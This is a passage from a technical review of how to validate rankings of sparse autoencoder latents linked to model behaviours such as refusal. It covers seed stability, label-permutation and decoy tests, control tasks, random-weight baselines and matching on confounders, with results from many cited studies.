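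| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | 32,768 | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | about 131,000 | 30% |

The sources use different models, types of SAE and matching rules, so only results from the same source are strictly comparable. Paulo and Belrose also found that, for a given model, the overlap falls as the dictionary grows, and that SAEs trained with an L1 penalty overlap more than those that keep a fixed number of latents active.

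Gerasimov and colleagues found that most latents reappeared in nearly every run or in almost none. The unstable ones fired less often, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and more often responded to surface details such as word fragments. The researchers then removed either a set of stable latents or four times as many unstable ones, to compensate for the difference in activity. Removing the unstable ones had much less effect on the SAE's reconstruction and on the model's next-token prediction.

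As a group, the unstable latents covered nearly the same region of activation space in every run, but each SAE divided that region differently. A ranking of single latents could therefore change between seeds even if the region behind the behaviour stayed the same. Grouping related latents should make a ranking more stable, and it also helps with copies and split concepts.

The amount of training data also affects which latents an SAE learns. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. For one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, the share of latents that closely matched the reference rose from 2.2% with 5 million tokens to 28.9% with 50 million. For an L1-penalised type, it rose from 28.4% to 47.3%. Reconstruction was already close to the reference with much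 less data, so good reconstruction doesn't show that individual latents are reproducible.

None of these three studies ranked latents by their relation to a behaviour, so they don't show how many latents in a top-20 list would recur after retraining. If top-ranked latents were typical of those that Paulo and Belrose found in Llama 3 8B, about six of the 20 would recur. The true number is probably higher, because a latent has to fire reasonably often to predict a common behaviour, and latents that fire often are more likely to recur.

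Researchers can measure how consistent the top-ranked latents are across SAEs by training several SAEs, ranking each one's latents and matching the top of the lists. Collecting more transcripts for a single SAE doesn't measure this. In a small experiment with five SAEs, *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) estimates how much the SAEs' reproducibility differs between topics. The choice of seeds contributed a standard error of 0.0038 to the estimate, compared with 0.0018 from the choice of documents. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, recommends reporting stability across seeds alongside reconstruction loss.

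### What agreement between probes shows

If a forest, a linear probe and the difference of class means all rank a latent near the top, its high rank is unlikely to be a quirk of one method. Their agreement doesn't rule out the other explanations, because all three methods work from the same table. They could also agree on the unused copy B, or on C, which only follows prompt length. If an unrelated latent matches the labels in the sample by chance, that match is in the data every probe uses.

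Comparing methods can reveal a probe's bias only if the methods have different biases. *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (2023) scores a ranking by its overlap with other rankings, or by how much they support its top neurons, so a ranking scores higher when it resembles the majority. Antverg and Belinkov's linear and probe-free rankings overlapped the most, which they attribute to a shared aim of finding neurons that separate the labels. Both rankings would also miss the exclusive-or pair E and F, so a tree that found the pair would score lower than either of them.

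An overlap far above chance can also come from a shared bias. Two lists of 100 latents drawn at random from an SAE with 131,072 would share 0.08 latents on average. If both methods instead drew at random from the 1,000 most active latents, their lists would share ten on average. A fairer baseline would draw random latents with the same activity as those on the lists.

Two random forests with fully grown trees would both rank latent D, the column of random numbers, as the most important, whatever their seeds. A logistic regression doesn't have this bias. With all latents on a common scale, a regression fitted to the 1,000 transcripts would usually give D a weight below 0.1, compared with about 1.4 for A.

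## Tests with shuffled labels and decoy latents

A more direct way to expose a mistake like ranking latent D first is to measure the scores the same probe gives to latents unrelated to the label. To get such latents, researchers either shuffle the labels or add artificial variables called *decoy latents*.

### The label-permutation test

For a ranking of latents by their relation to refusal, the test has five steps:

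1. Run the whole analysis on the real labels and record every latent's score.
2. Shuffle the column of labels, so that each transcript keeps its latents but gets the label of a random other transcript.
3. Run the whole analysis again, including any filtering of latents and tuning of the probe.
4. Store the scores, then repeat steps 2 and 3 a few hundred times.
5. For each latent, compare the real score with the stored ones:

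p = (1 + number of shuffles that score at least as high) / (1 + number of shuffles)

The added ones count the real labels as one possible arrangement. With 200 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is therefore 1/201, or about 0.005.

Shuffling the labels removes any systematic relation between the latents and the labels. It leaves the table of latents unchanged, so rare latents stay rare and copies stay copies, and there are still 500 refusals. In the running example, if an on/off latent is active in half of the transcripts, its difference in class means after shuffling varies around zero with a standard deviation of 0.032. With the real labels, the difference is 0.60 for A and 0.40 for C, or 19 and 13 standard deviations.

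The test also works for scores that favour some latents over others. In a fully grown tree, D has an impurity importance of 0.285 and A has 0.18. After the labels are shuffled, the whole impurity of 0.50 is noise, and D gets most of it. D therefore scores lower with the real labels than with shuffled ones, while A scores much higher. Altmann's corrected importance, a method from bioinformatics, uses this comparison to replace each variable's raw importance with a p-value from that variable's own scores under shuffled labels.

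Step 3 is easy to get wrong. Xiong and colleagues, for example, filtered 131,072 latents down to 1,000 by their mutual information with the label before training their hallucination detector. If all the latents were noise, the 1,000 that passed such a filter would still each score at least 2.67 standard deviations from zero, because the filter selects for extreme scores. Shuffling the labels but keeping the same 1,000 latents would then make all of them look significant, since each would reach its real score in fewer than 1% of shuffles. Repeating the filter after every shuffle avoids this, because the shuffled scores then also come from latents selected for their chance association with the labels.

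### One threshold for thousands of latents

Even with a correct p-value for every latent, a large dictionary produces many false positives. If none of 16,384 latents has any relation to refusal, about 164 will pass a test at the 1% level. If a researcher reads only the top 20, all of them could be false positives. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) points out that interventions have this problem too, since anyone who ablates thousands of latents will see some effects by chance.

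The standard correction keeps only the largest score from each shuffle. These maxima show how high the top score among the 16,384 latents gets by chance. If a researcher accepts only latents that score above 95% of the maxima, the chance of at least one false positive is about 5%. For independent on/off latents like those in the running example, this raises the required difference of class means from 0.08 to 0.15. A and C still pass easily, but the test would usually miss a latent with a true difference of 0.10.

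The Bonferroni correction instead divides the 5% level by the number of latents. Each latent would then need a p-value below 0.000003, which would take at least 300,000 shuffles. The largest-score method needs only a few hundred. It also adjusts for copies, because a latent and its copy get the same score in every shuffle, so the copy adds no extra chance of a high score by luck.

*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) uses shuffled labels to test the difference in a latent's mean activation between two groups of examples. Over 200 shuffles, the largest difference in each shuffle averaged 1.43, and 95% of these values lay between 0.60 and 3.34. With the real labels, the largest difference was 31.55, which no shuffle reached. The latent with this difference ranked 15th in the paper. The top-ranked latent had a difference of 11.87, also far outside the range of the shuffles.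 The ranking used standardised scores, but the test used raw differences because standardised scores were larger under random labels than under real ones.

The largest-score method requires scores that are comparable across latents. With impurity importance and fully grown trees, D would have the largest score in every shuffle, well over 0.18, so A would fail the test even though it is strongly related to refusal. One can avoid this by converting each latent's score into a p-value from its own shuffles and then taking the smallest p-value in each shuffle.

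Many published rankings come without a test using shuffled labels or decoy latents. In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) ran the robot-control model OpenVLA 50 times on each of ten household tasks, and 51.6% of the 500 runs succeeded. They trained an SAE with 2,048 latents on the model's activations. For each latent, they took the 30 runs in which it was most active over any 40 consecutive steps and calculated the success rate. Four latents had a rate of 3.3%, or one success in 30, and the highest rate was 93.3%.

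Rogers and colleagues report no label-shuffle test for this ranking, but they use baselines for two other claims. They compared their failure predictor, a logistic regression on all the latents, with a rule that always predicts the more common outcome at each time step. They also had a vision-language model describe what happens when a latent's activation rises, then tested whether the descriptions could identify new clips with high activation. The average AUC was 0.76, compared with 0.58 when they swapped in descriptions of other latents. This supports the descriptions but doesn't show whether the latents are related to failure.

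A rough calculation can substitute for the missing test. If the outcomes were random and the latents independent, the lowest and highest success counts among the 2,048 latents, each measured over its top 30 runs, would typically be 7 and 24. The observed extremes of 1 and 28 are very unlikely to be luck. The evidence is weaker for the two listed latents with 26 successes, since at least one latent would reach 26 by chance about 8% of the time.

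### Separate data for selection and evaluation

A permutation test shows whether a relation is stronger than chance would produce, but the top latent's score is still too high on average because the researcher chose that latent for its high score. Measuring how well the chosen latents predict requires transcripts that were not used to choose them.

Suppose a researcher searches 16,384 noise latents for the 20 whose class means differ most across 1,000 transcripts, then trains a simple probe on those 20. The probe would be right for about 69% of these transcripts and 50% of new ones. Cross-validation avoids this overestimate only if the researcher chooses the latents again within each training portion. Otherwise, the labels of the test transcripts have already influenced the choice.

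In *Tree Depth and Sample-Quality-Associated Features*, Chowdhury and Kamal (2026) study gene selection for classifying tumours, using only training samples for every step that involves the labels. They set aside 20% of the patients as a test set, which they use once, after fixing all the settings. In cross-validation, filtering out genes related to sample quality improved one classifier's accuracy by up to two percentage points, but the improvement did not hold up on the test set.

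Related examples also have to stay on the same side of the train-test split. If 20 transcripts come from rewordings of one request, a probe trained on 19 of them can classify the last one correctly without having learned anything general about refusal.

### Decoy latents

A researcher can add decoy columns that can't be related to the labels, instead of shuffling the labels. The forest then has real signal to fit, and the decoys' scores show how much importance an irrelevant column receives during that fit.

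*Boruta* is a widely used method of this kind. In each round, it adds a shuffled copy, called a shadow, of every variable still under consideration and fits a random forest to the enlarged table. A variable scores a hit if it is more important than every shadow. After several rounds, Boruta confirms variables with significantly more hits than expected by chance, rejects those with significantly fewer, and leaves the rest tentative.

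A shadow has the same values as the original column, so it is zero equally often and offers as many splits. But Boruta compares every variable with the best shadow, not with its own. In a fully grown tree on A, C and D, the latent D and its shadow would each get an importance of roughly 0.14 from splits that fit leftover noise. D would beat its shadow about half the time, as expected for a noise variable. A would pass with 0.18, but C would fail with 0.035, because C is an on/off latent and would be compared with the shadow of a continuous one. Since SAE latents differ widely in how often they fire, Boruta needs an importance score without this split bias.

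Tree depth can affect which features Boruta selects even when every column is continuous. The recommended depth in BorutaPy, the most used Python version, is 3 to 7. Chowdhury and Kamal tested this advice on 10,469 tumours of 33 cancer types, with 3,000 candidate genes. Boruta confirmed 472 genes with a depth limit of 5 and 1,659 without a limit. The top-500 lists from these two settings had about 270 genes in common. When only the random seed changed, the lists had about 460 genes in common with the limit and 480 without it, so the difference between settings was not just due to the choice of seed.

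A tree of depth 5 has at most 31 splits, and with 33 cancer types, these go to the broadest differences. Genes that separate similar cancers rarely get a split, so their importance rarely exceeds that of the shadow features. Forests limited to depth 5 found 16% of the strongest markers for the eight largest classes, while forests without the limit found 62%. A logistic regression had a balanced accuracy (the average over classes) of 0.889 on the top 50 genes from the unlimited forests, 0.849 on 50 genes drawn at random from the candidates, and 0.809 on the top 50 from the depth-5 forests. With a boosted-tree classifier, the depth-5 list did slightly better than random genes (0.831 compared with 0.819).

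In a second task with five subtypes of breast cancer, limiting trees to a depth of 5 gave nearly the same genes as leaving depth unlimited. Unrestricted trees were much shallower in this task, with a median depth of 12 compared with 33 in the first task. Chowdhury and Kamal used subsamples to trace this difference mainly to the number of classes rather than the number of tumours. In all their settings, a depth limit stopped mattering once it reached about three quarters of the median unrestricted depth.

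They recommend growing the trees without a depth limit, or first checking how deep they grow without one. A limit may matter less for a two-class label such as refusal, though they suggest that hard-to-separate classes also need deeper trees. Their advice doesn't apply directly to SAE latents, because gene measurements are all continuous and so don't reveal the split bias of fully grown trees. In either case, failing Boruta isn't evidence that a latent is irrelevant, because the forest may not have needed to split on it.

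Boruta is also slow. One run without a depth limit took 84 minutes for 3,000 candidates and about 6,700 tumours, so a researcher with 131,072 latents would have to filter them first. If the filter uses the labels, the shadows should go through it too. Otherwise Boruta compares latents selected partly for their chance correlation with the labels against shadows that were not selected that way.

A shuffled copy loses its relation to the other latents as well as to the label. *Knockoffs* preserve the former. Oh (2026), in *Truncated Out-of-Bag Probability Gain*, describes them as synthetic copies that allow researchers to select variables with a controlled *false discovery rate*, which is the expected share of false positives among the selected variables. The researcher generates the copies without looking at the labels, in such a way that swapping any latent with its knockoff would leave the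 joint distribution of the table unchanged. A probe then scores both:

Wⱼ = score of latent j − score of its knockoff

If latent j adds nothing to what the other latents say about the label, Wⱼ is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of large negative values therefore estimates how many of the large positive ones are due to luck:

estimated false share at threshold t = (1 + number of latents with W ≤ −t) / (number of latents with W ≥ t)

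Suppose that 40 latents have a W of at least 0.02 and three have a W of −0.02 or less. If the researcher selects the 40, the estimated false share is (3 + 1)/40, or 10%. The researcher uses the lowest threshold that keeps this share below the chosen limit. Accepting a few false positives finds more real latents than requiring a list with none, so it suits a list of candidates for further tests.

Knockoffs test whether a latent adds information beyond all the others, so, like conditional permutation, they reject latents that duplicate each other. B always equals A, so A's knockoff must also equal B, which makes it identical to A. W is then zero for both latents, and the method selects neither. It does select C, because C helps predict refusal even when A is known. Both methods require the researcher to model how the latents depend on one another.

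### Control tasks and selectivity

A test with shuffled labels can't detect a probe that memorises its inputs. When each example has an independent random label, what the probe memorises doesn't help on new examples, so its test accuracy stays at chance however flexible it is. But in real data, the same words or requests often appear in both the training and test sets, and a probe can do well by recognising them.

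In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from its activation vector in ELMo, a 2018 language model. They also trained probes on a *control task*, for which they randomly assigned each distinct word one of the 45 part-of-speech tags. If "dog" gets the adverb tag, it keeps that tag in every sentence of the training and test data. A probe can only solve this task by identifying the word and memorising its tag. *Selectivity* is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

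| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

On the real task, the three probes are almost equally accurate. But the large network does nearly as well with random tags, so its 97.3% is weak evidence that ELMo encodes parts of speech. Dropout, the most common way of restraining such probes at the time, didn't reliably help. When the task was to find the word that each word depends on grammatically, the large network was slightly more accurate on the control task than on the real one (93.0% against 92.3%). Low selectivity shows only that the probe could have memorised the real task.

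The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* includes control-task baselines in its standards for probing studies. To build a control task for a refusal probe, a researcher could give each request template a random label and keep it for all versions of that template. If a probe trained on these labels does well, some latents identify templates, and the probe's importance scores show which ones. A latent that ranks high on both the refusal and control tasks may predict refusal only because it identifies particular requests.

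Hewitt and Liang attribute control accuracy to the probe's ability to memorise. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, object that it also depends on the representation. They replace the separate classifier with a trained prefix, a series of vectors placed before the input that gets GPT-2 itself to output the part of speech. This method had an accuracy of 74.48% on the control task, compared with 69.58% for a neural-network probe and 48.75% for a linear one, and it would be the least selective of the three.

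When they replaced GPT-2's weights with random ones, accuracy on the same control task fell to 7.66% with the prefix, 45.71% with the neural network and 35.76% with the linear probe. Control accuracy therefore depends on the model's activations as well as the probe's capacity. To memorise a tag for each word, the probe must be able to identify the word from the activations, and training GPT-2 makes this much easier.

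Given this objection, selectivity can't be treated as a property of the probe alone. It can still be used to check whether memorisation could explain this probe's accuracy on these latents, since the control task uses the same latents. Hewitt and Liang use the fact that selectivity depends on the latents to compare layers of ELMo. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% and 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 compared with 26.0). They suggest that the first layer's small advantage in accuracy comes from making words easier to identify.

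### Choosing what to shuffle

A latent passes a shuffle test if the shuffle destroys a relation between the latent and the label. The meaning of a pass therefore depends on which structure in the data the researcher chooses to preserve when shuffling.

| What the researcher randomises | What stays the same | What a better real score shows |
|---|---|---|
| Labels of single examples | Overall share of refusals | Some relation to refusal |
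| One label per word or template | Repetition of words or templates | Prediction beyond what memorising achieves |
| Labels of whole transcripts | One label for all tokens in a transcript | A relation that holds across transcripts |
| Labels within groups | Share of refusals in each group | A relation within groups |

Shuffling labels in units that are too small lets too many noise latents pass the test. Suppose the table has 150 token rows for each of 1,000 transcripts, and a noise latent is either on or off for a whole transcript. Shuffling the labels of all 150,000 rows individually treats the rows as independent, which underestimates the spread of chance scores by a factor of about 12. About 83% of such latents would then pass at the 1% level. Shuffling whole transcripts reduces this to 1%.

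Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, use both whole-unit and within-group shuffles. They had Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B solve questions from 25 tasks by writing out their reasoning, and saved the activation vector at every token. They then ran each question again with an instruction to answer immediately, replacing the prompt's last activation vector with one of the saved vectors. They labeled each saved vector by whether the model answered correctly after the replacement. A linear probe predicted this label from the vector with an average AUC of 0.84 for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen. To test the probes fairly, they kept all vectors from one question in the same fold.

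Vectors from early in the reasoning succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could do well by estimating how far along a token is. Mehrafarin and Konstas therefore ran two control tasks. The *origin control* assigns one random label to each position in the reasoning, which a probe can predict only by identifying the position. The *within-position control* shuffles the real labels among vectors at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but no longer matches labels to the right questions.

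| Average AUC | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real labels | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| Origin control | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Within-position control | 0.552 | 0.532 |
| Selectivity, origin control | 0.221 | 0.197 |
| Selectivity, within-position control | 0.284 | 0.263 |

The origin control shows that the vectors contain information about position. The within-position control shows that this information helps little with the real task, since success rates alone allow an AUC of only about 0.55. The remaining selectivity of 0.284 and 0.263 must come from differences between vectors at the same position. Selectivity was positive for all 50 combinations of task and model, though only 0.042 for the weakest. Vectors at the same position could still differ because they come from different questions. If some questions are easier to rescue than others, a probe that detects easy questions would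 pass the within-position control. Only a shuffle within each question would exclude this.

Mehrafarin and Konstas also tested each probe on the other 24 tasks. In Llama, the average AUC was 0.71 between tasks of the same reasoning type, such as two arithmetic tasks, and 0.65 between tasks of different types. The 600 pairs of tasks are not independent, because each task appears in many of them, so the researchers shuffled the reasoning types among the 25 tasks rather than among the pairs. None of 100,000 shuffles produced as large a difference.

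A within-group shuffle would change the interpretation of the robot ranking. For three of the four latents with a success rate of 3.3%, all of the top 30 runs came from a single task, putting two moka pots on the stove. OpenVLA succeeded in only six of its 50 attempts at this task. Thirty of those attempts drawn at random would contain 3.6 successes on average, and at most one success about 3% of the time, so many of the 2,048 latents searched would do as well by chance. These three latents clearly pass a shuffle across all runs, but perhaps only because they respond to moka pots. The top runs of the fourth, latent 480, came from four tasks, so it is a better candidate for a general sign of failure. Rogers and colleagues describe the latents as markers of outcomes rather than causes.

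In the running example, a shuffle across all transcripts, scored by the difference of class means, rejects D and passes A, B and C. Shuffling only among prompts of similar length would also reject C, because C is constant within each group, so shuffling never changes its score. A would still pass, but the researcher has to suspect prompt length before choosing this shuffle. No shuffle can distinguish A from its unused copy B, because their columns are identical.

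## Untrained networks, input-only baselines and confounders

A latent that passes a shuffle test is related to the label, but the relation may come from the prompts rather than from anything the network learned. If a model refuses most prompts containing the word "explosive", any latent that fires on this word will predict refusal, even if it comes from an untrained network. To find out how much of a score comes from the prompts alone, researchers can repeat the analysis on a network with random weights, train the probe on simple properties of the prompt, or compare only transcripts that share a suspected confounder.

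### Networks with random weights

The random-network control keeps the original labels, which describe the trained model's behaviour. The researcher runs the same prompts through a copy of the network with random weights, trains a new SAE on the resulting activations and fits the same type of probe to the SAE's latents.

A network with random weights hasn't learned to refuse prompts, but its activations still depend on them. It maps each token to a fixed vector, and its layers apply fixed random functions to these vectors. The same word therefore tends to produce similar activations wherever it appears. This is probably why the linear probe of Li, Cotterell and Sachan kept most of its control-task accuracy after they randomised GPT-2's weights.

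Random weights can also preserve the structure that an SAE looks for. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, explain this with a simple model. Suppose that an activation vector is x = Dz + noise, where z lists the amounts of many concepts, almost all of them zero, and the columns of D are the concepts' directions. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

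Wx = (WD)z + new noise

The concepts now have different directions, but z hasn't changed, so the activations are still sums of a few items from a large dictionary. Random networks may also add sparsity. When Heap and colleagues passed word vectors through a small random network, SAEs could reconstruct the outputs from fewer latents than they needed for the inputs, and the same was true when the inputs were random noise. Heap and colleagues leave open whether preserved or added sparsity matters more in a full language model.

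Their main experiment used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on several versions of each model.

| Version | Layer weights | Token vectors | Automated description score (largest model tested) | Spread over different tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned | Well above chance | Grows in later layers |
| Re-randomised | Random, with the trained mean and variance | Random or learned | Similar to trained | Usually low |
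| Initial | Random, as before training | Random | Similar to trained | Usually low |
| Noise control | Learned | A new random vector at every occurrence | Near chance | High |

For the description score, a language model read passages on which a latent fired and described what they had in common. It then used the description to judge whether the latent really fired on marked tokens in a set of passages. The AUC of these judgments was about the same for trained and random versions of the largest model that Heap and colleagues tested. Explained variance and cosine similarity, which measure reconstruction, were also much closer between these two versions than between either version and the noise control. The description scores differed more in the smallest models, and earlier work on one-layer transformers had found a clear difference.

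A simple measure based on tokens better separated trained models from random ones. Heap and colleagues took each latent's strongest examples and calculated the entropy of its activation over different tokens, which is zero if the latent fires on only one token. This entropy rose from layer to layer in trained models but stayed low in random ones, so most latents in the random models responded to one or a few tokens even in late layers. In a model with its initial weights, for instance, one latent fired on "trainers" both in texts about coaches at a tennis club and in an advertisement for running shoes.

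Heap and colleagues found that latents from an untrained network can have descriptions as clear as those from a trained one. This weakens a common argument for trusting a ranking of latents by their relation to a behaviour, which is that the top latents have clear descriptions. They did not rank latents this way themselves.

The rankings can't be compared latent by latent, because the two SAEs have different dictionaries, so the comparison has to be between the probes' accuracy on held-out transcripts. If the probe on the random network predicts refusal as well as the probe on the trained network, then information that any network passes along is enough to predict the label, and the ranking is not evidence of anything learned. If the trained network's probe does better, training has made information about refusal easier to extract.

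Even then, the model may not use this information. Latent B, the unused copy of A, would contribute as much to the trained network's advantage as A does. The model may also use the information when the trained and untrained networks score equally. For example, it may have learned to refuse whenever it reads "explosive", a word for which both networks would have a latent. In this case, training added the step from the word to the refusal, which comes after the recorded latents.

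The random network would probably have a latent similar to C. With max pooling, a latent for a single common word is active in a larger share of long prompts than short ones, whatever the network's weights, so it would predict refusal for the same reason as C.

### Probes that see only the prompt

An even simpler control leaves out the network and gives the probe the prompt's length, topic or words. The usual version is a *bag of words*, which counts how often each word occurs and ignores word order. TF-IDF, a common variant, gives more weight to words that occur in few texts.

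The model computes its activations from the prompt, and the SAE computes its latents from those activations, so the latents can't contain any information about the label that the prompt lacks. If a probe on the latents beats a bag-of-words baseline, the network has made some of that information easier to use, for example by taking word order into account. If it doesn't, the ranking needs no explanation beyond the words themselves.

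The baseline works best as a starting point for adding latents. In the running example, a probe given only prompt length predicts refusal with 70% accuracy. Adding latent A raises accuracy to 80% and lowers the log loss by 0.24 bits, while adding C changes neither.

The same reasoning applies to SAEs. A probe on the raw activations receives the same input as the SAE, so comparing it with a probe on the SAE's features shows whether the dictionary makes prediction any easier. Two studies from 2025 made this comparison and reached different conclusions.

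*Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested SAE latents from the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models on detecting jailbreaks, harmful prompts and toxic text in several languages. The researchers summed each latent's activation over all tokens, set the result to 1 if the sum exceeded 1 and to 0 otherwise, and trained a logistic regression on all the latents. These SAE probes scored above 0.8 on macro F1, which combines precision and recall and averages over the classes. They often beat both TF-IDF and a logistic regression on the raw activations. When the researchers varied the amount of training data for toxicity detection, the SAE probes scored 0.85 to 0.90, the raw activations 0.80 to 0.85, and a small set of latents with the largest differences between class means 0.75 to 0.80. However, the small sets did better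 than the full set when results were averaged over all languages and layers, including tests in a language other than the training language.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found no consistent gain from probing sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents instead of raw activations on 113 datasets, mostly with Gemma 2 9B. The SAE probes were L1-regularised logistic regressions on the 16 or 128 latents whose means differed most between classes. The researchers trained five types of probe on the raw activations: logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, a small neural network and XGBoost.

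They compared what a researcher could achieve with and without SAE probes. For each dataset, they chose the method with the best AUC on validation data and then measured its AUC on test data. When SAE probes were among the options, one was chosen for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test AUC got slightly worse. SAE probes also didn't help on average with as few as two training examples or with very unequal classes. In a direct comparison with logistic regression, SAE probes didn't help when up to half of the training labels were wrong.

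SAE probes also often did worse when the test data differed from the training data. One latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English, but 0.64 on French translations of the prompts.

Kantamneni and colleagues trained trees only on the raw activations, using XGBoost with a depth of 2 to 5. Their study therefore doesn't show how a tree ensemble would perform on SAE latents. They also didn't evaluate importance scores from trees.

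| | Gallifant and colleagues | Kantamneni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Jailbreaks, harmful prompts, toxicity | 113 varied datasets |
| Tokens available to the SAE probe | All | Last token, and all in a follow-up |
| Tokens available to the raw-activation probe | Last token | Last token, and all in a follow-up |
| Latents | All, as on/off values | The top 16 or 128 |
| Other baseline | TF-IDF | Four more probe types |
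| Result | SAE latents usually better | No consistent gain |

The disagreement most likely comes from the number of tokens each probe received. Gallifant and colleagues gave the SAE probe every token but gave the raw-activation probe only the last one. Kantamneni and colleagues tested the effect of using more tokens in a follow-up on 60 datasets. SAE probes on the last token had beaten the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. With max pooling over all tokens, they beat the last-token baselines on 19.6%. When the baselines could also use all tokens, through a probe that learns how to weight them, the figure fell to 8.7%.

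This doesn't explain the advantage over TF-IDF, which also covers the whole text. Gallifant and colleagues point to the choice of latents and differences between tasks. They suspect that the full set of on/off latents keeps information about toxicity that a short list loses. Kantamneni and colleagues also tried on/off values and found no significant benefit.

Gallifant and colleagues also report a result about behaviour, which is more relevant to rankings. They used latents to predict whether the instruction-tuned 9B model would answer a factual question correctly. F1 was above 0.80 when the question came with its original context passage. Latents from the 2B model, recorded on the same questions, predicted the 9B model's success nearly as well as the 9B model's own latents, and sometimes better. Gallifant and colleagues rightly see this as a promising way for small models to monitor larger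 ones. But the 2B model's latents can't be part of the 9B model's computation, so they must predict its success because they reflect properties of the question and its context, such as difficulty, or because the two models have learned similar things. A high score for one of the 9B model's own latents could have the same explanation.

A second trained network is a stricter control than a random one. Neither produced the behaviour, but the trained network can detect topics and difficulty, which a random network mostly can't.

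### Holding a named confounder fixed

A baseline shows that properties of the prompt can predict the label, but it doesn't identify which latents depend on those properties. Finding them requires naming a specific property and testing the latents against it.

Sometimes reading the top latents is enough to suggest a confounder. In a dataset of texts by people and by ChatGPT, Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that identified the author type with an AUC of 0.82. It fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The AI texts in this dataset were more likely to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space, and the probe saw only the last token. A logistic regression on the raw activations had learned the same confounder, since it also responded most strongly to punctuation when the researchers ran it on other text.

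The most direct test is *matching*, which keeps a subset of transcripts in which the two groups are alike in the suspected property. In the running example, C is active exactly when the prompt is long. The 500 refusals include 350 long prompts and 150 short ones, while the other 500 transcripts include 150 long and 350 short. A researcher can keep 150 long and 150 short prompts from each group. C is then active in half of each group, so its difference of class means falls from 0.40 to 0, and its mutual information with refusal also falls to 0. The difference for A is still 0.60.

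Matching discards 400 of the 1,000 transcripts here, which raises the standard deviation of a chance difference from 0.032 to 0.041. Shuffling labels only among prompts of similar length, or adding length to the probe as another column, tests for the same confounder without discarding any transcripts. All these methods depend on measuring the confounder well. If "long" covers everything from 100 to 1,000 tokens, refusals may still be longer on average within that group, and a latent that tracks length will then keep part of its score.

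### Latents for reasoning or for its wording

Texts with and without the property of interest are hard to match on wording because wording varies in so many ways. Researchers can instead insert the suspected words into texts that lack the property and check whether the sparse autoencoder latent fires. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* for latents that seem to represent reasoning.

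Researchers compared written-out reasoning, such as worked solutions to mathematics problems, with ordinary web text. The labels describe the text, not the model's behaviour. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 latents whose mean activation differed most between the two classes, relative to the standard deviation. They found the words and short phrases that activated each latent most strongly and inserted a few of them into the web text.

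Between 45% and 90% of the latents responded to the inserted words, including weak responses where the average activation rose by as little as 0.2 standard deviations. In the 14 combinations that Ma and colleagues report in most detail, 23% to 66% of latents had a large response of at least 0.8 standard deviations.

For latents with no clear response, they used Gemini 3 Pro to hypothesize what each latent detects and look for counterexamples, by writing non-reasoning texts that should activate the latent and paraphrasing passages of reasoning so that it would stop firing. None of the 248 latents tested this way met their criteria for a reasoning latent. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to formal phrases such as "We are given". The criteria are strict enough that a latent that tracked reasoning imperfectly would also fail.

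Ma and colleagues suggest that the SAE's preference for few active latents contributes to the problem. In their model, the activation on a passage of reasoning consists of a fixed cue, such as the word "wait", and a part that varies with the content and is spread over many directions:

h = a·v₁ + b·g

Here v₁ is the direction of the cue and g is a random vector spread over k − 1 other directions. An L1 penalty of strength λ reduces every coefficient by λ/2 and sets those smaller than λ/2 to zero. Suppose a = b = 1, λ = 0.4 and there are 100 other directions. The cue's coefficient falls from 1 to 0.8. The varying part has coefficients of about 0.1 each, so most become zero. By the bound in the paper, at most 5.4% of its squared length remains. The remaining latents distinguish reasoning from other text almost entirely by the cue. Ma and colleagues present this only as motivation for their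 tests, because it leaves out how real SAEs learn their dictionaries.

### Screening for artefacts in multiple-choice answers

In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) made the most systematic check for named confounders. They looked for latents behind wrong answers to multiple-choice questions in the 1- and 4-billion-parameter instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models. Multiple choice makes it easy to measure how close the model came to another answer. The *margin* is the model's score (logit) for the correct letter minus its score for the highest-scoring wrong letter, so a negative margin means a wrong answer.

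The questions came from eight datasets: CommonSenseQA, TruthfulQA, HaluEval, Wiki-FACTOR, Med-HALT, MMLU, SciQ and FEVER. The researchers presented each question in three prompt templates and four answer orders, and asked for a letter alone, a letter followed by reasoning, or reasoning followed by a letter. This gave almost 1.5 million prompts. Averaged across datasets, the smaller model answered 43.8% of questions correctly and the larger one 58.6%. Probes on SAE latents at the last prompt token distinguished wrong from correct answers with an average AUC of 0.715.

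Because every question appeared in many versions, the researchers could measure how much a latent's activation depends on the format. They calculated four scores:

- The *option-letter* score is the share of a latent's variation that the correct letter explains when question and template stay the same.
- The *template* score is the share that the template explains when question and answer order stay the same.
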